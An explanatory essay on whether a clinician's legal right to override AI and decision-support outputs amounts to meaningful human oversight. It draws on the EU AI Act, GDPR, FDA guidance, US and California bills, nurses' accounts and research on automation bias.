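# Does a right to override amount to meaningful human oversight of AI?

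## What an override is and what the law requires

A right to override is a person's right to reject a computer system's advice and act on their own judgement instead. Lawmakers rely on it when they regulate AI in medicine and other fields where a wrong output can do serious harm. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give the people who oversee them the ability to override, and bills in the United States would guarantee clinicians the right to do so. For more than two decades, doctors and pharmacists have used prescribing software that warns them of dangers but lets them proceed anyway, and researchers have recorded how they respond. Medicine is therefore a good place to examine how much oversight a right to override provides.

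### An alert and a recommendation

In an imaginary but ordinary case, a 74-year-old woman comes into hospital with a urinary infection. She already takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. A doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's current drugs and finds the pair in its table of interactions. The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so the combination may cause bleeding. A window opens showing the two drugs, a severity grade, a line about the risk of bleeding and three buttons: cancel the antibiotic, stop the warfarin, or keep both. The doctor keeps both and, when asked for a reason, picks "will monitor" from a short menu that also offers "benefit outweighs risk" and "patient has tolerated this before". The order goes through,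 and the software records the time, the doctor's name, the warning and the reason.

Two very different doctors could have left that line in the log. One knew about the interaction before the window opened. She had checked that the bacteria resist the other tablets her patient could take, lowered the warfarin dose and booked a clotting test for the third day. The other has closed dozens of such windows since the morning and picked the top item on the menu to get rid of this one. Both used their freedom to override and left the same entry, although the patient's safety depends on which doctor treated her.

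AI can give a different sort of advice. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, describe a system that analyses prostate MRI scans together with clinical data and sorts the cases into three groups: clear with high confidence, clear with low confidence, and probable cancer that needs attention. Suppose the system puts a man in the third group. A radiologist looks at the dark patch it has marked on his scan, judges it to be bleeding from an earlier biopsy, and reports no significant cancer. She has rejected the system's advice simply by writing a report that departs from it, without having to dismiss a window or choose a reason from a menu.

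An inattentive doctor would tend to override the alert, because it arrives after she has made up her mind and overriding lets her go on as planned. The radiologist sees the model's output before she has finished forming a view, so inattention would push her towards agreeing with it. Her model is also harder to check. Someone wrote the warfarin entry in the interaction table, and any doctor can look up the pharmacology behind it. The model's output comes from numerical weights fitted to a large number of past scans, and the radiologist's main way of testing it is to read the scan herself.

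In the workflow that Shojaei and colleagues describe, the model's output stands as the final diagnosis when it rates a scan as clear with high confidence, and a radiologist reads only the remaining scans. They cite a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this type of triage. The workload falls because nobody looks at the cleared scans, which also means that nobody can exercise a right to override if the model has missed a cancer in one of them.

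Both programs are clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings, predictions or advice, whether it uses fixed rules or AI. An alert, such as the warfarin warning, is a message that warns a clinician against an action or prompts one. An AI recommendation is a diagnosis, risk score or proposed action that a trained model produces for a person to accept or reject. An override is a decision that goes against the system's advice, including dismissing an alert and continuing. The definition doesn't depend on whether the decision was wise, so the careful doctor and the hurried one both overrode the alert.

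### What Article 14 asks of the system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them at work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for example, is a deployer. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 sets out what human oversight of those systems means.

Article 14 first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including the interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, according to the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Act does not define effective oversight, but the article's next paragraph says its purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's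 other requirements. Oversight is thus a last safeguard after risk management and accuracy testing. This requires much more than a right to reject outputs, because a person who never notices a bad output would not reduce those remaining risks.

The measures have to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the context of use. A provider can build them into the product, or specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

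- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too heavily;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
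- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The right to override, in point (d), is one of five abilities the article lists. To use it well, a person would also need the abilities in points (a) to (c), which are to understand the system's weaknesses, guard against trusting it too much, and interpret its output correctly. As written, the article therefore requires more of a vendor than adding a "reject" button.

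Point (b) names automation bias, a finding from psychology that people tend to accept a system's output without enough checking. It singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for people's decisions, as most clinical AI does. The duty is modest, since overseers must only be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. A radiologist trained on automation bias may be fully aware of it and still miss the next wrong output. Article 14 has no matching provision about people who dismiss correct output, which is the failing that hospitals worry about most with drug alerts.

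Paragraph 4 also requires only that the provider supply a system that allows people to do these five things, not that anyone actually does them. Paragraph 5 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. No equivalent requirement applies to medical systems, so a hospital can comply with the wording of point (d) while using a tool whose output nobody has ever overridden.

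Under the amended AI Act, the provider's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for, including the technical means that help deployers interpret output (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Neither Article 14 nor the list of required documents calls for measuring how many wrong outputs the overseers catch.

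### What Article 26 asks of the hospital

Under Article 26(2), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of these, a right to override supplies authority. But a junior doctor who may click "reject" and has to justify each rejection to a sceptical department head may not have that authority in practice. Competence, training and support affect whether the person can tell a good output from a bad one, and has the time and backing to try.

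It is hard to say how much the hospital must spend on this. The next paragraph of Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The hospital therefore largely decides whether a radiologist gets four minutes or fourteen for each scan, although she could cite the requirement for "necessary support" to argue for more time. Hospitals must also monitor how the system performs and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If the logs show what the model advised, and the hospital knows what the clinician then did and how the patient fared, it could work out whether clinicians overrode the model when it was wrong, but Article 26 does not require it to do so.

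The Act also used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026, they need only take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. Article 26 still requires the overseers of high-risk systems to have competence and training, so the people a hospital names to that role must meet a higher standard than its staff in general.

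Hospitals do not seem ready for that. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for the Act's obligations. They argue that hospitals must train clinicians well before enforcement begins, because the Act requires them to assign competent overseers and nobody can usefully override a system without knowing how it tends to fail. Breaches of the high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

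Medical device law adds little on human oversight. Medical software in Europe already has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which governs safety and clinical evaluation. Shojaei and colleagues sorted the duties that follow a product's launch into ten groups and compared the AI Act with the MDR. Human oversight was one of only two groups that leaned strongly towards the AI Act, with at most a partial counterpart in the MDR. They also concluded that official guidance on oversight was still limited. Without fuller guidance, "effective" oversight currently means roughly what providers and hospitals can defend.

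### Which medical systems, and from when

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU safety law listed in the Act's Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The MDR and the EU regulation on laboratory diagnostics are both on the list. AI devices in MDR classes IIa, IIb and III need such an assessment and so count as high-risk. The MDR's classification rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, a few of which concern health care.

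| Software | Route | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices in class IIa, IIb or III, such as the prostate MRI tool | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that triages emergency patients, or ranks emergency calls | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
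| AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare services | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Drug alerts that run only on rules written by people | Generally none | Not applicable |

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. But the AI Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to generate output, and its preamble excludes those that merely execute rules defined by people. The warfarin alert would normally fall outside the Act. Article 14 therefore does not apply to most of the software whose overrides researchers know most about.

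Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, human involvement, such as a clinician having the last word, cannot by itself keep a system out of the class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The degree of involvement may still help a vendor argue that its tool does only limited or preparatory work. Osborne Clarke explains that, under the same draft, a triage tool that is also a medical device has to satisfy both routes in parallel, which would seem to bring it under the oversight rules at the earlier date.

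None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to the dates in the table because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

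Even after the new dates, the rules will not apply to a good deal of software. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Under the generous interpretation in the regulation's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model by then may keep selling further units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could therefore buy an unaltered 2027 model in 2030 without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline alone does not settle how many public hospitals count as public authorities.

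Article 14 may also come to apply less fully to medical devices. A new provision lets the Commission limit the application of certain articles, including Articles 9 to 15 but not Article 26, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The MDR currently contains little on human oversight, so it would be hard to argue that it gives equivalent protection on this point.

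The larger uncertainty is the revision of the MDR itself. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices. The European Parliament's health committee has since backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The July regulation made a similar change for machinery. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply directly, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. If legislators treat medical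 devices in the same way, the oversight duties for most clinical AI would depend on which of the AI Act's requirements the Commission writes into device law.

### Token involvement in data protection law

European data protection law addressed the problem earlier. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee routinely apply automated results without any actual influence on the outcome, because the decision still counts as solely automated. Human involvement must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who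 considers all the relevant data.

Article 14 concerns what people are able to do with a system, while the test in the data protection guidelines also considers what they routinely do. A right to override that nobody exercises is therefore weak evidence of human involvement under the guidelines. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though a person at the lender formally decides. A hospital whose staff nearly always follow an AI score might face a similar argument, at least where the score determines something as serious as access to treatment.

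The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the distinction into statute. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result. The UK now permits more automated decisions, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health data. The EU may also change its rule, as the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

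### Independent review under FDA guidance

American law uses the clinician's judgement for a different purpose, to help decide whether software is regulated as a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support software from the definition of a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's final guidance from January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, one of which rules out programs that analyse medical images. The condition that concerns oversight requires the software to be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient (statutory wording reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

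FDA does not regulate software as a medical device if it meets all four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls such software "non-device" decision support. EU law makes human oversight an additional duty for high-risk systems, whereas US law treats a clinician's ability to check the software's advice as a reason to exempt it from device regulation altogether. The warfarin alert could qualify for this exemption, since it can show the doctor the interaction behind it. The prostate tool works on images, so it could not qualify however carefully the radiologist reviews them.

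To allow independent review, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The software should also present relevant information about the individual patient, along with what is known and unknown, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. This information lets a clinician check the advice instead of having to trust or ignore a bare score.

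FDA's position is that a professional may be unable to independently review the basis of software's advice when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has moved this idea from one condition to another without changing its overall approach, and still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. The idea is sound, and it applies beyond emergencies. A doctor with twenty patients waiting may have no more time to examine an explanation than one with a patient in cardiac arrest. But FDA's test depends on the software's intended use, not on the doctor's workload. Article 14 has no express requirement about time.

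### Ability and control

These laws can give a clinician the ability to reject an output, along with training, information and the standing of a competent colleague, but they cannot ensure that she rejects the right outputs. Suppose that a model makes a hundred recommendations, ten of them wrong, and that two clinicians each override ten. One overrides exactly the ten wrong ones. The other overrides ten at random, so on average she removes one error, leaves nine in place and adds nine more by rejecting correct recommendations, assuming that the correct advice was the only acceptable course. Both clinicians have the same legal authority and the same override rate, and both pass a test of actual influence on the outcome, since each has changed ten decisions.

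To control a system, therefore, a person must reject its wrong outputs much more often than its right ones, which means her catch rate must be well above her false override rate. The law grants in advance the ability to override in each case, but whether clinicians with that ability meet this standard can only be seen across many cases, in the ordinary conditions of a ward or a reading room.

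## The view that legal authority to override is the basis of control

A clinician must be free to reject any AI output without risking her job before she can reject the wrong ones more often than the right ones. Nurses' unions in the United States, and the legislators who support them, base their case on this. In their view, a nurse has no control over a system if her employer can discipline her for disagreeing with it, even if its screen is clear and she understands the model well. National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, has drawn up a "bill of rights" for nurses and patients that includes a right to override decisions made by AI.

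### How the threat of discipline works

California Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote a bill on the subject this year after nurses told her that their bosses expected them to follow the software's output. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she described a "double bind" in which a nurse who follows a wrong output gets the blame and one who overrides it risks retaliation.

The threat can change what nurses do even if no employer ever carries it out. Suppose wrongly following an alert would harm the patient exactly as much as wrongly rejecting it. For the patient's sake, a nurse should reject the alert whenever she thinks it more likely wrong than right. Now suppose her manager questions every override and never questions a nurse who follows the system. She will be questioned for rejecting the alert even if she is right, so she rejects it only when she is very sure it is wrong, say 90%. She follows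 every alert that she considers between 50% and 90% likely to be wrong. Her knowledge of the patient hasn't changed, and a better explanation on the screen would help only if it made her at least 90% sure the alert was wrong.

Employers can discourage nurses from overriding an algorithm in subtler ways than dismissal. *A.B. 2575* (2026), the California Nurses Association's briefing for legislators, also mentions performance penalties, heavier workloads, and staffing and productivity software that pushes nurses to follow the algorithm's output. The association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, cites no case or count of nurses punished for an override. This is a weakness, although if fear of punishment deterred every override, there would be no cases to cite.

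Nurses have particular reason to care about formal authority because they work under doctors' orders and hospital protocols. *Why nurses are protesting AI* (Healthcare Brew, 2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center needed a doctor's approval to question the results of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Under such a rule, a nurse who sees that an alert is wrong still has to find a doctor before she can act.

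### What nurses told their union

Campaigners most often quote figures from a survey that National Nurses United ran among its own members between 18 January and 4 March 2024. More than 2,300 registered nurses responded. Among nurses whose facilities use a scoring system to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Among those whose facilities use devices that capture images and sound to assess things such as pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the software's assessments.

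Both percentages apply only to nurses in facilities that use the technology in question. Healthcare Brew reported the 40% as a share of all respondents, and the union's own magazine left out the restriction when its editor cited the 29% (Hwang, 2024, *Risky Business*). The union's announcement doesn't give the response rate, the sampling method or the size of either group. The union was also campaigning against hospital AI at the time, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that some American nurses work with scores they cannot change, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many do.

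Nurses can sometimes act against software output they cannot change. For example, a nurse who cannot correct the software's description of a wound may still be able to dress the wound as she thinks best. Acuity scores leave her less room to do this. They measure how ill a patient is and predict how many hours of nursing the patient will need, and hospitals use them to set staffing. Half of the respondents said their employer used algorithms for this, and 69% of those nurses said the computer's measurement did not match their own assessment. A nurse who thinks the score is too low will still have the number of colleagues it produced unless she has the power to change the staffing decision itself.

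Nurses at Keck Medicine of USC, a hospital system in Los Angeles, obtained something close to a legal right to override without a statute. When management introduced an acuity system called Clairvia, the nurses demanded a written commitment that bedside nurses would remain responsible for classifying patients. Hwang recounts that they were preparing to picket when management issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on the nursing hours needed. Allysha Shin, one of the nurses, said it was now up to them to enforce it, shift by shift. Nurses without a strong union could hardly have won such a memo, which is a reason to put the right into law.

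### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, gave the most detailed account of the problem in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A few years ago he was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take her to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

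When Hart examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's own account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but told Scientific American that AI supports its care teams' judgement and does not supersede it. The magazine does not report that anyone disciplined Hart. But the episode fits the unions' argument well. Hart had the relevant knowledge and had reached a decision, so a better screen would not have helped. He lacked the standing to enforce his decision, and the patient got different treatment because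 a doctor happened to be within earshot.

The alert may well have been right that the woman had sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for. A reviewer who checked only whether she had sepsis might count his refusal as a mistaken override, though by his account it protected her. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the magazine a more general reason for letting clinicians at the bedside make the final decision. He said that models mostly analyse electronic records and miss much of what clinicians notice, such as how patients walk or answer questions.

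### What the federal bill would require

Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It is still a bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

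The Right to Override Act defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an output. It covers technology that supports decisions by using algorithms or models to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, whether those algorithms or models are "based in clinical practice guidelines" or derive relationships from training data. The bill would therefore cover a sepsis alert that applies a published checklist of vital signs, although the EU's AI Act normally would not. The bill would probably also cover the warfarin warning, unless a court decided that a table of drug interactions is not a clinical guideline. Hospital records of how doctors and nurses respond to ordinary alerts are therefore direct evidence about software that the bill covers.

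The protected group includes home health aides, professionals who decide for insurers whether to cover a treatment, and independent doctors with admitting privileges at a hospital. Their employer, or the hospital that admits their patients, would have to adopt a policy that keeps the system's outputs from replacing their independent judgement. The policy would also have to let them override an output "in a timely manner" if they judge at the time that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law.

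That wording makes the professional's judgement the test, so a hospital could not forbid an override merely because a manager disagreed with it. The bill does not define "timely", but a rule requiring every nurse to find a doctor first would be hard to defend when minutes mattered. But the right covers only decisions within the professional's scope of practice. It would have supported Hart's refusal to give the fluids, though he would still have needed a doctor to order the dopamine.

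The sponsors would require more than permission to override. Employers would have to train staff in how to use and override the system, when an override is appropriate, how the developers built the system, and where it may be limited or biased. They would also have to set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members from any union that represents the clinicians. The committee would advise on policy and meet at least quarterly to review how it was working. Management would have to consider the committee's findings but could reject them.

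### Who may see the override data

Another clause in the Right to Override Act would require the employer's policy to prohibit sharing override data about a named professional, or about a group small enough that its members could be identified. Override data includes records of following the system as well as of departing from it. The clause has exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law. The bill would still let employers review the performance outcomes of the system itself.

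The ban is understandable because ranking nurses by how often they disagree with the software would discourage disagreement, even if no manager ever mentioned the ranking. But the same records are the obvious way to find out who overrides well. Suppose a hospital finds that its clinicians reject a fifth of correct sepsis alerts, and that three people account for most of those rejections. It could publish the overall figure, but the bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether the hospital's data analysts could give the three names to a supervisor who would retrain them. In a department with only three radiologists, even a departmental average might identify people.

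Hospitals could probably still measure the catch rate and false override rate for large groups, which is mostly what is needed to judge human oversight. They would find it harder to correct the individuals behind a bad result.

### Penalties for retaliation

The bill's ban on retaliation covers much more than dismissal. An employer could not respond to an override that complies with the bill by giving the professional a worse schedule, a poor performance review, a smaller raise or less chance of promotion, or by revoking her admitting privileges. A general clause also bans any other action, or failure to act, that leaves her materially worse off. The bill separately protects people who complain, testify or discuss a possible violation with a colleague.

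The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations. Professionals could also sue in federal court, where a judge could order reinstatement until the case was decided. Statutory damages would run from $5,000 to $20,000 for punishing an override, and from $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who exercises her rights or complains. An employer could not use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep the dispute out of court. The Department of Health and Human Services would separately enforce the rules on policies, training and committees, the way it enforces health privacy law.

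The standard of proof may matter more than the sums. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burdens of proof from a law that protects whistleblowers in aviation. The employee has to show only that the protected conduct contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. A hospital that fired a nurse a week after an override could not avoid liability merely by pointing to her late paperwork.

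The Right to Override Act states that it does not protect clinicians from malpractice or negligence claims over care provided through an override. This answers part of the worry that the sponsors are licensing carelessness, but it also leaves in place one of the pressures that might make a clinician hesitate to override.

### California's bill and the veto

The most advanced attempt to put this view into law came in California this year. Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February, with the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation as co-sponsors. At first it also required health facilities to give clinicians information about the systems they used. The June version of the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) would have required facilities to provide, on request, an inventory of their systems and summaries of each one's intended use, training data, validation and known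 risks. Those duties were removed in August, after state agencies estimated that the bill would cost them several million dollars a year.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), kept two protections. It declared that workers providing direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement, and it banned employers from retaliating against them "based solely on" their overriding or relying on a system's output. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept the output. The word "solely" made this ban much weaker than the federal one, because an employer with any other genuine reason could argue that it had not broken the law.

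The other protection concerned lawsuits. Suppose a model rates a patient as low risk, a nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies of sepsis. If the family sues the hospital and the developer, they may reply that the nurse's failure to override the output was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the death. That defence can free a defendant from liability altogether. AB 2575 would have barred it, though defendants could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault or that they themselves had taken reasonable precautions. The clause followed from the unions' view of control. If the right to override exists to protect patients, the companies that build and buy the software should not be able to use it to avoid liability.

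AB 2575 covered less software than the federal bill. Its final definition of clinical decision support included only AI that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so it probably would have excluded an alert that ran on fixed rules.

The Assembly gave the bill final approval on 31 August by 51 votes to 16. Hospitals and doctors' groups had objected that it would shield clinicians whose overrides harmed patients. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. He said the retaliation clause would make the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law, decide questions of clinical standards beyond that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac. Bihorac notes that Newsom did not discuss the clause on lawsuits in his veto message.

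Governor Newsom's objection has some force, although legislators had anticipated it. The bill said the Commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met her clinical duties. But if a hospital suspended a nurse who had dismissed a sepsis alert, and said the reason was poor care, the Commissioner would have to decide whether that was the real reason. She probably could not do so without forming some view of the care.

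The federal bill largely avoids the difficulty because it protects overrides that the professional herself judged appropriate. But this means it protects a nurse who judges badly in good faith as fully as one who judges well, at least against her employer. A law that protected only sound overrides would need someone with clinical expertise to identify them. California could have given that task to a panel of clinicians or a licensing board.

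### What California enacted

Newsom signed Assembly member Mia Bonta's AB 1979, which the nurses' association had also sponsored. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent professional judgement when decision support informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July version of the bill also gave clinics and group practices the duty to protect clinicians' judgement.

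AB 1979 affirms the principle but lacks the specific bans on retaliation and on the "failure to override" defence that were in AB 2575, which did not pass. A nurse punished for an override might argue that her hospital had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve her judgement, but that argument is untested. AB 2575 would have given her an express right to complain to the Labor Commissioner.

The vetoed bill mattered more to the unions. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, National Nurses United said the veto gave hospital corporations "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills organised labour had pressed him to sign. Both of the bills it lost concerned health care workers.

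Other state measures resemble AB 1979 more than AB 2575. California's SB 903, which Newsom vetoed on the same day, calling it too broad, would have required a professional to interpret mental health questionnaires that AI had scored. Under an earlier California law, SB 1120, only a licensed professional may make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas has required practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records the AI creates. These measures assign a decision or a check to a human, but their main provisions do not address what an employer may do to a clinician who disagrees with the software.

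### Which outputs protected clinicians would reject

Legal protection from discipline would lower the confidence a nurse needs before she overrides an alert. In the earlier example, she would begin to reject alerts that she thinks are between 50% and 90% likely to be wrong. If her confidence is accurate, more than half of those alerts are wrong, and patients benefit. If she is overconfident and only one in ten is wrong, she discards nine correct warnings for every error she removes. The case for such a law therefore depends on how good clinicians' judgement is in the doubtful cases where fear of discipline now stops them from overriding.

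The unions' evidence does not show whether nurses or acuity scores are more accurate. In the survey, 69% of nurses said that an acuity score differed from their own assessment, and the union takes this to mean that the score was wrong. Nurses who spend the shift with a patient may well know better, but the survey did not compare either assessment with the care that patients turned out to need.

A trial at UC Davis Health offers some support for the nurses. For about a year, the hospital tested BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and sent alerts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that nurses had noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device. The hospital said it dropped the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. This suggests experienced nurses are good at noticing when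 a patient is getting worse. The trial did not test whether they know which of a system's warnings to dismiss, which is a different skill.

Beebe has also said that everybody on her unit knows the sepsis warning system is unhelpful. She has sent patients to intensive care without the system ever issuing a warning, and Hwang cites research in which a widely used sepsis system missed more than 67% of cases. A right to override does little about such misses, because there is no warning to reject and a nurse has to notice the danger herself. The right matters more when the system does give a warning, but a nurse who has learned to distrust the system may dismiss a correct alert as readily as a false one. Epic says a newer version of its sepsis model performs better, but staff who formed their opinion on the old one may be slow to change their minds.

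AB 2575 would have protected clinicians whether they relied on an output or overrode it, so it gave them no particular reason to check the output. S. 2997 goes further by requiring training in when an override is appropriate. It also directs employers to look for "incorrect or biased outputs that require frequent override", which assumes that clinicians who often reject outputs have found something wrong with them, when they may instead have stopped reading them.

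## The view that the right to override is nominal and shifts blame

Legal protection makes it safer for a nurse to reject a bad output, but she first has to notice that it is bad. Some scholars and doctors think she usually won't, because people are poor at detecting a system's errors. They argue that laws that assume she will notice cause harm themselves, by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system then hurts someone, the person who could have overridden it takes the blame instead of the people who built and bought it.

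### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the fullest version of the argument. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. He used "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular output when the system produces it, which is also what a right to override protects.

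Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Read literally, such a rule no longer applies once an agency adds a token human approval. Another fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green replied that officials tend to use this discretion badly. American judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London, who were free to reject a facial recognition system's matches, judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

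The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it, but together they suggest that a person must be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information herself. Judges could already override the system when they made the decisions Green criticised. On understanding the system, he cited experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. On weighing the information, he cited research on automation bias, which training reduces but does not remove.

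Green also gave a reason, taken from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, to expect staff to be poor at detecting an algorithm's mistakes. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. It then asks the same staff to pick out its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

This reasoning is weaker at a hospital bedside than in a courtroom. A nurse can check a score by taking the patient's blood pressure again, while a judge deciding on bail has to guess what a defendant will do months later and has little to check the score against. Much of Green's experimental evidence also came from laypeople, so it supports general doubt about human oversight better than it supports any estimate of how many errors a trained clinician would miss.

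### How oversight makes a weak system acceptable

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing offenders. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, but it allowed the score on condition that judges used their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

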